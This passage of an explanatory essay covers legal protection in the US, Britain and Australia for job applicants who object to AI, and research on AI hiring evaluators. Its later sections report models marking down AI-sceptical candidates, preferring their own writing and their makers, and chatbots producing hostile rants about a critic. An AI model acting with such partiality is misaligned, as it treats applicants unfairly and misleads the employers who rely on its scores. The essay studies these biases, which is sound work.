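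In all these places, D would have to find out what happened. A rejection letter won't mention the campaign, and an audit under Local Law 144 wouldn't check whether it affected the decision. In the EU, D can ask for the personal data the hospital holds and, if software made the decision alone, for meaningful information about the logic involved. In the United States, D might have to sue before seeing the evaluator's instructions, and would need enough evidence of bias to keep a judge from dismissing the case before then.

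## When objection to AI is a protected belief

Applicant C, who refuses on grounds of conscience to use generative AI, may have a legal claim that applicant D lacks. US federal law lets a private hospital reject D for political campaigning. But it forbids religious discrimination, and it treats some moral convictions as religious even if they don't involve a god. British law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religion. Whether an employer may lawfully give C a low score for refusing AI therefore depends on C's reasons, the country, and how much the refusal would burden the employer.

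### Religious accommodation in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars public and private employers with at least 15 staff from refusing to hire someone because of religion. Since 1972 it has also required them to accommodate the religious practices of applicants and employees unless this would cause "undue hardship". Accommodating someone means adjusting a job requirement that conflicts with their religion, for example by letting them swap shifts to keep the Sabbath.

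An employee who sues normally has to show three things, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website about AI and the law:

1. The employee has a sincerely held religious belief that conflicts with a duty of the job.
2. The employee told the employer about the belief and the conflict.
3. The employer dismissed, threatened or otherwise penalised the employee for not performing the duty.

The employer can still win by proving undue hardship.

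Job applicants may be protected even if they never tell the employer they need a religious accommodation. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), a clothing chain turned down Samantha Elauf, who had worn a headscarf to her interview. She hadn't mentioned her religion, but staff suspected she wore the scarf for religious reasons. The Supreme Court held that an employer can break the law if one of its motives is to avoid an accommodation, even if it only suspects the applicant would need one. If the hospital set its evaluator to reject people with religious objections to AI, C could sue without having asked for an exemption. C's case would be weaker if the model marked down the refusal without being told to, because nobody at the hospital would have been trying to avoid an accommodation.

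The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, interprets religion to include sincere ethical and moral beliefs (Mollman, *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*, 2026). Personal preferences and political and economic views don't count (Osmonbekov, *As bosses push workers to use AI*, 2026). A belief can qualify even if only one person holds it, former EEOC chair Jenny Yang says in *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

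C therefore doesn't need a religious leader to have condemned AI. Pope Leo XIV warned in an encyclical in May 2026 that AI threatens human dignity, but he didn't tell Catholics to avoid it. A Catholic who sincerely believes that using AI is wrong could still ask for an exemption.

Many objections mix religion with worries about jobs or the environment. Solowey, Steinberg and Evans (2026), in *Flashpoints In Focus*, advise employers to treat a mixed request as religious. They would allow more questions about sincerity if, for example, an employee first complained that a tool was hard to learn and mentioned religion only after hearing that the tool was compulsory. They also note that some employees now use AI to write their requests for exemption from AI, which an employer might reasonably ask about.

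### What counts as undue hardship

For decades, many lower courts let employers refuse any religious accommodation that cost more than a trifling amount. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian mail carrier, had refused to work on Sundays after the Postal Service began delivering Amazon parcels that day. The Court held that an employer refusing an accommodation must show that it would result in "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business", given the employer's size and operating costs. The employer must also consider alternatives, such as voluntary shift swaps, before refusing. Colleagues' dislike of a religion, or of making exceptions for religion, doesn't count as hardship. The Court left lower courts to decide whether Groff should win.

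Suppose the hospital receives 300 pay queries a week. An employee using a generative tool spends two minutes on each, while C, the payroll manager, would spend six without it. If C had to answer them all, the refusal would add 20 hours of work a week, which a court would probably call substantial. If clerks answer most of them and only 15 reach C, it would add one hour. The hospital could also move some AI-dependent tasks to a colleague, one of the options in FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use*.

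Solowey and colleagues think a company might not have to excuse a paralegal from summarising filings with AI if the work would take four times as long by hand. But they advise employers to measure the lost time instead of just asserting it. An employer would also struggle to prove hardship if other staff were quietly ignoring the tool without consequences. An exemption that is reasonable now may be an undue hardship in six months, so C's protection could shrink as the hospital comes to depend on AI, even if C's belief and the law stay the same.

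### Two exemptions in 2026

At least two American workers obtained religious exemptions from using AI in 2026. Erin Maus, a software engineer at a large tech-entertainment company in North Carolina, asked for hers in April and received it in May, before the pope's encyclical, according to Gizmodo's *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions*. Maus belongs to Unitarian Universalism, a liberal religion with no fixed creed. She argued that using AI conflicted with her faith's emphasis on the inherent worth of every person, and also raised ethical and environmental concerns, Corporate Compliance Insights reports. She now writes and reviews her code by hand. Her employer agreed to this even though programming is one of the jobs where AI saves the most time.

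David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, has been a humanist for about 30 years. His humanism is an ethical system without a god, centred on human flourishing and people's responsibility for their own choices. He objects to generative AI because he thinks it takes over part of a person's thinking, but he doesn't object to autocorrect. The university had encouraged staff to use AI without requiring it, and Durman applied for an exemption in August in case that changed. Officials met him and his lawyer to discuss the sincerity of his views, then approved the request on September 25.

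The exemption covers only Durman's own use of AI. He may still have to attend meetings that involve it, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through sites that run on it. The university can review the arrangement as his job changes.

Both employers granted the requests, so no court ruled on them and neither case sets a precedent, as Nugent (2026) points out in *The right to not use AI at work*. Maus and Durman were also already employed by people who knew their work. Durman was able to explain himself in a meeting, but an applicant whom an evaluator has ranked 140th out of 300 never gets that meeting.

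Nugent questions part of Durman's argument. Someone who wants to take responsibility for their decisions could read an AI's output and judge it for themselves. Another humanist might even think it immoral to refuse a tool that makes people more productive. These are fair points in a philosophical debate, but an American court would be unlikely to consider them.

### The miner who refused a hand scanner

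The closest precedent is the case of Beverly Butcher Jr., who had worked at a West Virginia coal mine for 35 years when its owner, Consol Energy, introduced a hand scanner to record attendance. Butcher, an evangelical minister, believed the scanner was a step towards the Mark of the Beast, which the Book of Revelation associates with the end of the world. According to Fisher Phillips' *Mark of the Beast Workplace Concerns Lead to Half Million Dollar Verdict*, the company tried to reassure him by suggesting that he scan his left hand, because the biblical passage mentions the right, and by showing him a letter in which the manufacturer promised that its product did not assign the Mark. Butcher retired in protest. He later learned that the company had let colleagues with injured hands type their employee numbers on a keypad.

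The EEOC sued on Butcher's behalf. A jury awarded him $150,000, and the trial court added $436,860 in pay and lost benefits, according to JD Supra's *The Devil Is in the Biometric Scanner*. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2017. The judges wrote that neither the company nor the court should "question the correctness or even the plausibility" of Butcher's religious understanding.

American lawyers disagree about whether similar objections to AI will succeed. In *Pope's Warning Raises Prospect Of AI, Faith Friction At Work* (Cullen, 2026), David Walton, who represents employers, predicts that they will "fail miserably" because he sees no legitimate connection between AI and religion. His reason looks weak after Butcher's case, because a court that won't judge whether a scanner leads to the Mark of the Beast probably won't judge whether a chatbot offends God. Cost is a better reason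 to doubt that these objections will succeed, since Consol admitted that the keypad would have cost it nothing extra, while payroll work without AI may well take longer.

Butcher's case is most useful to an applicant who objects to being interviewed by an AI. An employer that lets some candidates talk to a person instead because of a disability will find it hard to refuse a candidate who asks for religious reasons. Solowey and colleagues similarly argue that where state law lets people opt out of an AI tool, an employer can't claim that allowing them to opt out is an undue hardship, because the law already requires it.

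### The five British criteria

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects religious and philosophical beliefs, including those of job applicants. The test for a philosophical belief comes from *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009), in which Tim Nicholson, a property company's head of sustainability, said he had lost his job because of his belief in a duty to act on climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify. Personnel Today calls the criteria five hurdles:

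1. The person genuinely holds the belief.
2. It is a belief, and not an opinion or viewpoint based on the information available at present.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It deserves respect in a democratic society, fits with human dignity and doesn't violate other people's fundamental rights.

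As of July 2026, no employment tribunal had ruled on whether opposition to AI meets these criteria, according to Cintra's *The AI Conscientious Objector*. Its author, who works for a payroll and HR company, had heard from a client whose employee objected to a basic AI awareness session in which staff would draft a letter or email with AI and then review it.

Suppose C believes that generative AI should not replace human judgment. C could show that the belief is genuine by pointing to past conduct, such as turning down a job that required using a chatbot. A tribunal would be more doubtful if C asked a chatbot for legal advice at home. The subject is weighty because it concerns who makes decisions about people's lives. The belief should also easily meet the requirement of respect, since the appeal tribunal said in *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021) that this requirement excludes only extreme beliefs,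 such as those akin to Nazism.

The distinction between belief and opinion is harder to apply to C. It comes from the case of Andrew McClintock, a magistrate who didn't want to place children with same-sex couples because he thought there was too little research on the effects. The appeal tribunal treated this as an opinion that more evidence could change. C has the same kind of opinion if C thinks AI should not replace human judgment because it still makes too many mistakes, but C probably has a belief if C would object even to an AI that never made a mistake. Applicant B's remark that "these tools make things up" is an opinion under this test, but B's view that a person should answer for the result might be a belief.

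C also has to explain what "replace" and "judgment" mean. Payroll software already calculates tax without a person deciding the amount, and C presumably accepts that. Durman's distinction between autocorrect and tools that take over thinking is the kind a tribunal would look for. Tribunals have rejected vaguer convictions. A market support assistant at the fashion company Mulberry refused to sign a copyright agreement because she believed that people have a right to own their creative work, and the appeal tribunal upheld a ruling that her belief lacked the necessary cohesion. People who object to AI because of how developers obtained their training data could face the same problem. Ethical veganism is protected, although a tribunal held that ordinary vegetarianism is not.

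C's belief could therefore qualify if C holds it as a principle and applies it consistently. Some beliefs about AI's moral status could also qualify, such as the conviction that AI systems may be conscious and that it is wrong to put them to work.

Even if C's belief were protected, C might still have to use AI, because British law has no general duty to accommodate a belief. An employer that rejects C for holding the belief commits direct discrimination, which it can rarely justify. If it requires every payroll manager to use generative AI, it may commit indirect discrimination, but C would have to show that the rule puts people who share the belief at a particular disadvantage. The employer could then defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as answering pay queries on time. An unusual belief is harder to rely on in Britain than in the United States, because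 an indirect discrimination claim depends on a disadvantage to a group.

### A belief and an objectionable way of expressing it

Applicant D could also argue that the campaign for a halt to frontier AI expresses a philosophical belief, perhaps that humanity should not build systems it can't control. An English hospital might reply that it objects only to D's posts, not to the belief. *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025) explains when that reply works. A school had dismissed Kristie Higgs, a pastoral administrator, over Facebook posts that criticised teaching about gender and same-sex relationships. The Court of Appeal ruled in her favour.

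Under *Higgs*, an employer can't act against someone merely for expressing a protected belief that it or others dislike. It may act if the way the person expressed the belief was objectively objectionable, but its response has to be proportionate. The hospital could not reject D for writing that frontier AI development should stop. It might have a defence if D had published the home addresses of AI engineers.

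A later case, which Cameron and Dalmau describe in *UK: Balancing Protected Beliefs*, shows how this applies to job applicants. Touchstone, a mental health charity, offered Felix Ngole a support job and then searched for him online. It withdrew the offer after finding news stories about posts in which he had called homosexuality a sin. An employment tribunal held that withdrawing the offer was direct discrimination but that later refusing to restore it was lawful. The appeal tribunal sent the case back because the first tribunal had not properly examined the reasons for each decision. Touchstone would have broken the law if it had acted simply because its clients might be unhappy that Ngole held those beliefs.

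An employer that uses an AI background check needs to answer the same questions. A "reputational risk" score of 8 out of 10 for D's posts doesn't show whether the problem is D's belief or D's language. If the hospital rejects D because of the score, it will struggle to prove that it objected only to the language, or that it considered a milder response.

### Applicant C in three countries

Australian law is less helpful to objectors without a religion. The Fair Work Act bars employers from acting against people because of their religion, but in a 1983 case about the Church of Scientology, the High Court linked religion to belief in something supernatural. O'Halloran (2026) says in *Can workers refuse to use AI on religious grounds?* that a purely moral objection to AI is therefore unlikely to qualify. As of May 2026, no Australian court had ruled on a religious objection to AI at work.

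The table shows whether the law on religion or belief would protect four possible reasons for C's refusal.

| C's reason | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| God forbids leaving moral choices to machines | Yes, if sincere | Yes, if sincere | Probably |
| Humanism requires people to think for themselves | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| AI should not replace human judgment, however accurate it is | Only if the belief is like a religion in C's life | Possibly | Probably not |
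| AI gets too many tax codes wrong | No | No | No |

Suppose C scores 80 for payroll skills, the evaluator deducts 10 points for refusing to use generative AI, and the hospital interviews everyone with at least 75. The hospital would lose one hour of work a week because of C's refusal. If C refuses because of humanist beliefs, an American hospital that leaves the deduction in place probably breaks federal law. A British hospital may also break the law, since it would struggle to justify the requirement as proportionate. In Australia, C would probably have no claim based on religion. If C refuses because AI gets tax codes wrong, the law on religion and belief allows the deduction in all three countries. If the hospital would lose 20 hours a week, C might lose a claim in all three countries even if the objection were religious.

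The evaluator can't work out these costs from a cover letter, which doesn't show how many queries reach the manager or whether a colleague could take them. It also has no good way to judge C's sincerity. It would be safer to score C's payroll skills, record the refusal separately and leave the question of an exemption to a person who can talk to C. Rejecting applicants based on the signs in Lau's account of Zapier's lowest level would be risky. Those signs include avoiding AI out of ethical concerns, so an evaluator could reject people with protected beliefs along with people who had never tried the tools.

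### Conscience and reasoned doubt

Title VII can require an employer to treat C, who refuses to use generative AI, better than an equally qualified applicant who refuses because an earlier tool kept getting tax codes wrong. Under strict viewpoint neutrality, their reasons for refusing would make no difference. The Supreme Court said in *Abercrombie* that the law "does not demand mere neutrality" towards religious practices but gives them favoured treatment.

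This seems unfair to the second applicant. Suppose she recorded 40 wrong tax codes in one month. Her reason is more useful to a hospital than C's, but only C might get an exemption. British law can even penalise people for being open-minded, because a view that would change with new evidence looks more like an opinion than a belief. Applicants would then have a reason to present their doubts as settled beliefs.

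Defenders of the law reply that it protects people from having to choose between losing their job and doing what they believe is wrong. The second applicant can use the tool, check every tax code and still have a clear conscience. If she is right about the errors, she can show the hospital her record, and the hospital has its own reasons to listen. If the law protected every strongly held opinion about workplace tools, an employee could refuse to use spreadsheets, and employers might have to defend ordinary management decisions in court.

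This reply is convincing when someone asks to be excused from part of the job, but less so when an evaluator penalises an opinion. Applicant B has doubts about AI, uses it anyway and isn't asking for an exemption. The hospital could ignore B's opinion without changing anybody's duties, so the burden of exemptions is no reason to let the evaluator mark B down. The distinction between conscience and doubt can also be hard to apply in practice. A payroll manager may refuse to rely on a tool both because its record makes her distrust it and because she believes it would be wrong to approve nurses' pay based on figures she doesn't trust. A better tool would change her distrust without changing her sense of duty to the nurses, and a tribunal would have to decide which of the two explained her refusal.

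## Whether AI evaluators favour people who trust AI

Mao and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether evaluators take marks off for doubts like applicant B's. Other studies show that models favour AI as a subject, AI-written text or, in some cases, the company that made them. Those findings make a bias against sceptics more plausible, but the studies did not measure it.

### Four versions of the same résumé

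The 566 résumés that Mao and colleagues used came from a set of 2,484 in 24 job categories, and each had a self-introduction of 50 to 500 words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote the introductions to suit four kinds of candidate:

- The trusting candidate has confidence in AI, thinks human judgement is often slow, inconsistent or biased, and pushes to automate work.
- The sceptical candidate knows AI well but considers it error-prone and insists on human oversight.
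- The neutral candidate uses AI for tasks such as drafting and analysis, keeps the work traceable and takes no side.
- The silent candidate never mentions AI and stresses communication and reliability instead.

Seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI acted as screeners. A screener saw the job role and two versions of one person's introduction, without the rest of the résumé, and had to name the stronger candidate. Models sometimes favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They summarised the outcomes with a signed preference score:

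score = 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons.

Ties count as neither wins nor losses. A score of 100 means the version named first in the column heading always won, 0 means no overall preference, and a negative score means the other version won more often. The last column comes from a separate test in which different people competed.

| Model | Trusting v. neutral | Neutral v. silent | Trusting v. sceptical | Silent v. sceptical | Trusting v. sceptical, different people |
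|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.20 | 43.10 | 50.70 | 9.36 | 5.02 |
| GPT-4o | 36.58 | 81.28 | 80.74 | 12.90 | 5.74 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5.66 | 46.64 | 54.60 | 54.24 | 7.16 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −34.46 | 72.00 | 55.66 | 58.30 | 2.68 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 2.82 | 9.02 | 42.04 | 6.18 | 19.36 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −2.42 | 50.36 | 45.22 | 61.84 | 0.54 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 15.90 | 70.32 | 52.74 | 21.22 | 3.58 |

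Every model preferred the trusting, neutral and silent versions to the sceptical one. GPT-4o's score of 80.74 means the trusting version beat the sceptical one in 81% to 90% of comparisons, depending on how many were ties. The models differed much more when comparing the trusting version with the neutral one. GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash had scores of almost equal size but opposite sign, and Claude-4.5-Sonnet's score was close to zero.

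For someone like B, who could delete the sentence about AI, the comparison between silence and doubt matters most. With Claude-4.5-Sonnet and the two Gemini models, the silent version beat the sceptical one with scores of 54 to 62. With GPT-4o the score was only 13. GPT-4o mainly rewarded people for mentioning AI, since it favoured the neutral version over the silent one with a score of 81. The sceptical version also mentions AI, so its doubts apparently hurt it slightly more than the mention helped.

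### When different people compete

In the main experiment, both versions had the same career, so a screener had little except the stance to judge by. Mao and colleagues therefore also compared different people in the same job category. Suppose Ana and Ben both want a sales job. The screener first compares a trusting Ana with a sceptical Ben, then a sceptical Ana with a trusting Ben. If Ana wins both times, her stance made no difference, and the pair counts as a tie between the two stances. If the trusting candidate wins both times, the stance decided the result.

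Most of the effect disappeared. Across the seven models and the three comparisons with the sceptical version, the scores ranged from 0.18 to 19.36, with a median of about 4. GPT-4o's score of 5.74 means that, in every 100 pairs, the stance changed the result in the trusting candidate's favour about 6 more times than in the sceptic's. All 21 scores still went against the sceptic. However, they have no margins of error, and the results of a few pairs could account for the smallest.

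Real shortlists probably fall between the two tests, because an employer choosing the last person to interview usually compares nearly equal candidates.

### How strong the preference is

A signed preference score measures how often a model favours one version over the other, not how strongly. When a model's answer probabilities were available, Mao and colleagues counted a win whenever the averaged probabilities differed by at least 0.002. A screener that favoured the trusting version by 51% to 49% in every pair would score 100, the same as one that favoured it by 99% to 1%. When only the model's choice was available, they required a version to win in both orders, which is a stricter test.

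This matters because many employers score applicants one at a time. Suppose the hospital's evaluator gives B 81.9, and would give 82.0 to the same application without the doubts. If it had to choose between the two applications, it would choose the one without the doubts every time. But B would lose an interview only if the cut-off fell between those two scores.

Mao and colleagues used forced choices because models tended to give real résumés uniformly high scores, which made separate scores hard to compare. An earlier, informal experiment had two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, score résumés separately. It changed the titles of publications on a résumé, for example from a paper on AI misuse to one on AI overregulation, or added a statement for or against AI at the top. The average scores showed no clear bias in either direction. The experiment was small, but its result is what one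 would expect from a consistent, slight preference.

### What else differed between the versions

The four versions also differed in more than their attitude to AI. The trusting candidate deploys AI tools, automates workflows and relies on data, which an evaluator could take as a sign of experience. The sceptic advocates manual verification, which could seem slow. The neutral candidate documents assumptions and routinely reviews work. These are good habits in any office, and they might explain why Gemini-3-Flash preferred that version even to the trusting one.

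Tone is harder to rule out. Mao and colleagues kept the sceptic professional and constructive, so open hostility can't explain the result. But someone who warns that a tool often fails still sounds less positive than someone who praises it, and models may mark down any warning. None of the candidates doubted anything other than AI, such as outside consultants or a new accounting system, so we can't tell from the experiment whether models mark people down for doubting AI in particular or for expressing doubt about anything.

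Two other explanations look less likely. GPT-4o wrote all four versions, so a general preference for AI-written text can't explain the differences between them. The screeners also don't seem to have been looking for AI skill alone. By design, the sceptic knows AI well and the silent candidate doesn't, yet all seven models preferred the silent candidate. But the sceptic's knowledge may have barely shown, because GPT-4o had instructions not to invent qualifications and to change as little as possible.

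### The simulated boards

Mao and colleagues called the effect "LLM nepotism" and worried that it could reinforce itself. If screeners favour people who trust AI, those people may later run the organisation and hand more decisions to AI. To explore this, the researchers had GPT-4o play five-member boards whose directors all shared one of the four attitudes. The boards voted by majority on short business proposals, some sound and others with one fatal flaw. In one kind of flawed proposal, the projected savings exceeded the department's whole budget. In another, an AI agent could spend money without limit.

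The table shows the share of proposals that each board approved.

| Board | Sound proposals | Flawed proposals to hand decisions to AI | Flawed ordinary proposals | All flawed proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 100% | 72.2% | 86.5% |
| Neutral | 100% | 94.7% | 58.3% | 77.0% |
| Silent | 97.5% | 55.3% | 47.2% | 51.4% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 13.2% | 16.7% | 14.9% |

The sceptical board caught most of the flaws and approved as many sound proposals as the trusting board. Its approval rate for flawed proposals was 13.5 percentage points lower when they were labelled as AI-written than when they were labelled as human-written. The label made no difference to the trusting board.

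This is weaker evidence for hiring sceptics than it seems, because GPT-4o was following instructions when it played the directors. The researchers gave each director the same description that had shaped the résumés, which told sceptical directors to favour manual verification and trusting ones to be confident in AI. Every director also received an analysis of the proposal, with a note that an autonomous AI agent had produced it. For a model told to doubt AI, that note was an obvious cue to look more closely. This may be why the sceptical board also rejected ordinary proposals with bad arithmetic, which had little to do with AI.

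The experiment shows how GPT-4o acts out four attitudes, and real directors may behave differently. The greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues is better evidence about humans. In that experiment, people with less favourable attitudes to AI let fewer errors through.

The step from biased hiring to uniform boards is also doubtful. Suppose each of five board seats goes to the winner of a contest between one trusting and one sceptical candidate, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its score of 5.74 for different people implies that the trusting candidate wins about 53% of the time. The chance that trusting candidates take all five seats is then

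0.53<sup>5</sup> ≈ 4%,

compared with 3% under a fair judge. With Claude-3-Haiku, which had the highest score, it would be about 8%. The effect could build up over several rounds of hiring and promotion, but one round would rarely produce a board like those in the simulation.

### Newer models and their enthusiasm for AI

All seven screeners date from 2024 or 2025, and AI companies have since released much more capable models. The screeners also ran without the step-by-step reasoning that many current models can do before answering. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on later models. Among the seven, newer models weren't consistently fairer. The score for preferring silence about AI over doubt was 6 for Claude-3-Haiku and 62 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, although Claude-4.5-Sonnet showed much less bias when it compared different people.

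*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) gives more recent evidence on how models treat AI as a subject. The researchers asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 from mid-2026, for the top five options in investment, study, careers and start-ups, using 100 different wordings. About 75% of the lists included AI, usually in first place. This could be good advice, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The researchers therefore also asked questions with answers they could check.

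In one set of questions, Trabelsi and colleagues asked the models to estimate salaries for 2,004 jobs from U.S. Department of Labor records. Half were AI jobs, which the researchers matched with other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

In a follow-up with 495 matched pairs, the researchers swapped only the job titles. The occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions stayed the same. Giving a job the AI title instead of the other one raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. The AI jobs in these pairs did pay more, but only by 2.7%, so the models exaggerated the difference by about 7%:

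1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.07.

All 11 models overestimated pay by more for AI jobs than for matched non-AI jobs. They also overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI programmes had awarded, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. General enthusiasm for technology would therefore not fully explain the results.

The salary test swapped job titles, so it is weak evidence of how a model would judge a jobholder's opinions. Someone who spends every day exposing the failures of AI systems may well have an AI job title. A model could overestimate that person's salary and still mark down their cover letter. The swapped titles also differed by more than the word "AI", because the records contained too few pairs that differed by that word alone.

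### Applications that AI wrote

A sceptic could lose marks without stating any opinion about AI, because people who avoid AI write their own applications and an AI evaluator may prefer AI-written ones. *AI AI Bias* (2024) tested whether models acting as agents choose goods and work presented by a model over those presented by a person. It found evidence that they do, and described this as implicit discrimination against humans.

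Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a similar bias in hiring. They took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI became common, and had several models write their own versions. As evaluators, the major models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own versions over the human ones, where zero would mean no preference. The researchers controlled for content quality. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were less consistent. For example, DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own résumés over Llama 3.3's, while GPT-4o did not consistently prefer its own to those of other models.

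Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. Accounting, which is close to payroll work, was among the worst-affected fields.

Applicant C, who refuses to use generative AI, would be at a disadvantage with such an evaluator, while Applicant B, who uses it for first drafts, might not be. Self-preference can therefore penalise conduct that often goes with a view about AI. But because the evaluator is responding to the writing, an AI enthusiast who wrote a résumé without AI would be at the same disadvantage as C, and a sceptic who had a chatbot polish theirs might benefit.

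The effects were smaller when every applicant used AI. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. When evaluators saw only the letter, candidates whose letters came from the most favoured model scored 0.45 points above the average. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points.

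Some strong candidates could still lose their places if they used a model that evaluators disfavoured while weaker candidates used one that evaluators favoured. Pagan and colleagues found that this happened to about 2 of 25 strong candidates in the worst combination. Measurable features of the writing explained most of the preference, above all how closely the letter matched the job advertisement.

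There are two reasons to be cautious about the sceptic penalty. The screeners in Mao and colleagues' experiments saw only introductions, and their preferences might have been weaker if they had seen whole résumés. A sentence about human oversight might also lose marks because it is irrelevant to the job, whatever opinion it expresses.

### Loyalty to AI and its makers

There is some evidence that models favour their own kind, as the word "nepotism" suggests. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models give extra weight to an answer when other AI systems agree on it, although they don't discount a human consensus. But in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), all eight models gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms when asked directly, with average gaps of 5 to 31 points. Trabelsi and colleagues cite the same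 research as evidence that models may nevertheless favour algorithms in practice.

A model's supposed identity can also affect how it judges applicants. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate candidates for a marketing job on a seven-point scale. Each candidate praised one AI model and dismissed another. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it rated the candidate who praised GPT 5.17 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When it was told that it was Gemini, it rated them 5.05 and 5.12. In all eight comparisons, the candidate who praised the model's supposed identity scored higher, by 0.06 to 0.18 points.

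This is the closest the research on self-preference comes to people's views about AI. But every candidate liked one AI model and disliked another, so the experiment doesn't show how an evaluator would treat someone who distrusts them all. It does suggest a way to check whether GPT-4o marks sceptics down for criticising its own kind. If it does, giving it a human identity should reduce the penalty. When Mao and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a human HR expert, its preference for the trusting version over the sceptical one fell only from 80.74 to 78.62.

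Some models also favour the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and preregistered their main analysis. They measured partiality on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favourable about that company and entirely unfavourable about the others. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear partiality. In one example, a Claude model read about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and advised the user not to change anything significant about their relationship with the company.

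An evaluator with this tendency might think less of an applicant who criticises its maker, but Finke and Casper did not test that. Their models discussed companies and did not rate the companies' critics. The researchers also checked the models that graded the answers, a task closer to an AI evaluator's, and found no partiality. However, nobody had told the graders which company's model wrote each answer, whereas a job applicant may criticise a company by name. The newest models were the least partial at all four companies where the researchers found an effect, which may mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

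People wondered whether chatbots resent their critics before any of these experiments. The journalist Kevin Roose had a strange conversation with Sydney, a Microsoft Bing chatbot, and his account went viral. For months afterwards, readers sent him screenshots of other chatbots being oddly hostile about him, according to an excerpt in Longreads from The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (2024). One was a version of Meta's Llama 3, released more than a year after the Sydney story. When a user asked how it felt about Roose, it produced a rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose." Roose thought chatbots had learned from the web to associate his name with Sydney's demise.

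The story is only an anecdote. Readers had more reason to send a hostile answer than a dull one, and none of the chatbots was assessing Roose for a job. But it suggests that a model may have learned a prominent critic's opinions in training. Deleting those opinions from an application would not hide them, and a swap test on cover letters would miss the problem. This could affect Applicant D if the campaign for a halt to frontier AI made the news, but not B, whose doubts appear only in a cover letter.

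### Bias or fair inference

A penalty for sceptics could be fair if they did the job worse than other people with the same qualifications. The experiments by Mao and colleagues can't show whether they do, because they include no data on job performance after hiring. Suppose that, among equally qualified payroll managers, 80% of those who voiced doubts about AI in their applications went on to do the job well, compared with 82% of the others. An evaluator whose scores represent the chance of success could fairly score the sceptics 2 points lower. If it scored them 7 points lower, the other 5 points would be bias. If the sceptics did better than the others, perhaps because they caught more errors, any penalty would be bias.

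Such data would take years to collect, and employers would have them only for the people they hired. Researchers could learn something sooner by giving screeners better evidence of skill. For example, both versions of B's application could report the same score on a test with planted errors. If screeners had been treating doubt as a sign of poor skill, most of the penalty should disappear. If the penalty remained, it would need some other justification.

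Researchers could also ask experts to rate how much an applicant's doubts about AI matter in each occupation, then check whether the evaluator's preferences follow those ratings. They might not, since GPT-4o's preferences pointed in broadly the same direction for chefs as for other workers.

It would also help to test doubts about something other than AI. Suppose one payroll manager distrusts a new accounting package and checks its figures by hand, and another does the same with an AI tool. If both lose equally often to a candidate who voices no doubts, the screener is probably penalising caution in general. B would still lose marks, and the hospital might still miss out on someone good at catching errors, but the cause would not be a preference for people who trust AI.

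## What audits of political bias show about judging people

Researchers have audited language models for political bias for several years, so they know much more about how models handle party politics than about how they treat people who distrust AI. Most audits measure a model's answers about political issues such as immigration. Others measure how its answers change when users reveal their politics. Only a few measure how it rates people, or their work, when given a person's party or nationality. These few are the most relevant to hiring, because an AI evaluator also rates people.

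### What models say about political issues

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* by turning real requests to chatbots into 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about". They combined each template with 212 issues in neutral, positive and negative wordings, producing about 2.5 million prompts. In November 2024, they tested eight models with a sample of 1,000 templates and used one of the eight, Llama-3.1-70B, to classify each response as for, against or neutral.

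When prompts were worded neutrally, every model took the same position in at least half of its responses on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 that position was for or against rather than neutral. For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had recorded their opinions on the website iSideWith. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of them. Those 20 issues may not be typical, and the comparison doesn't show what caused the lean. A model might support same-sex marriage because its maker trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, not because Democrats support it.

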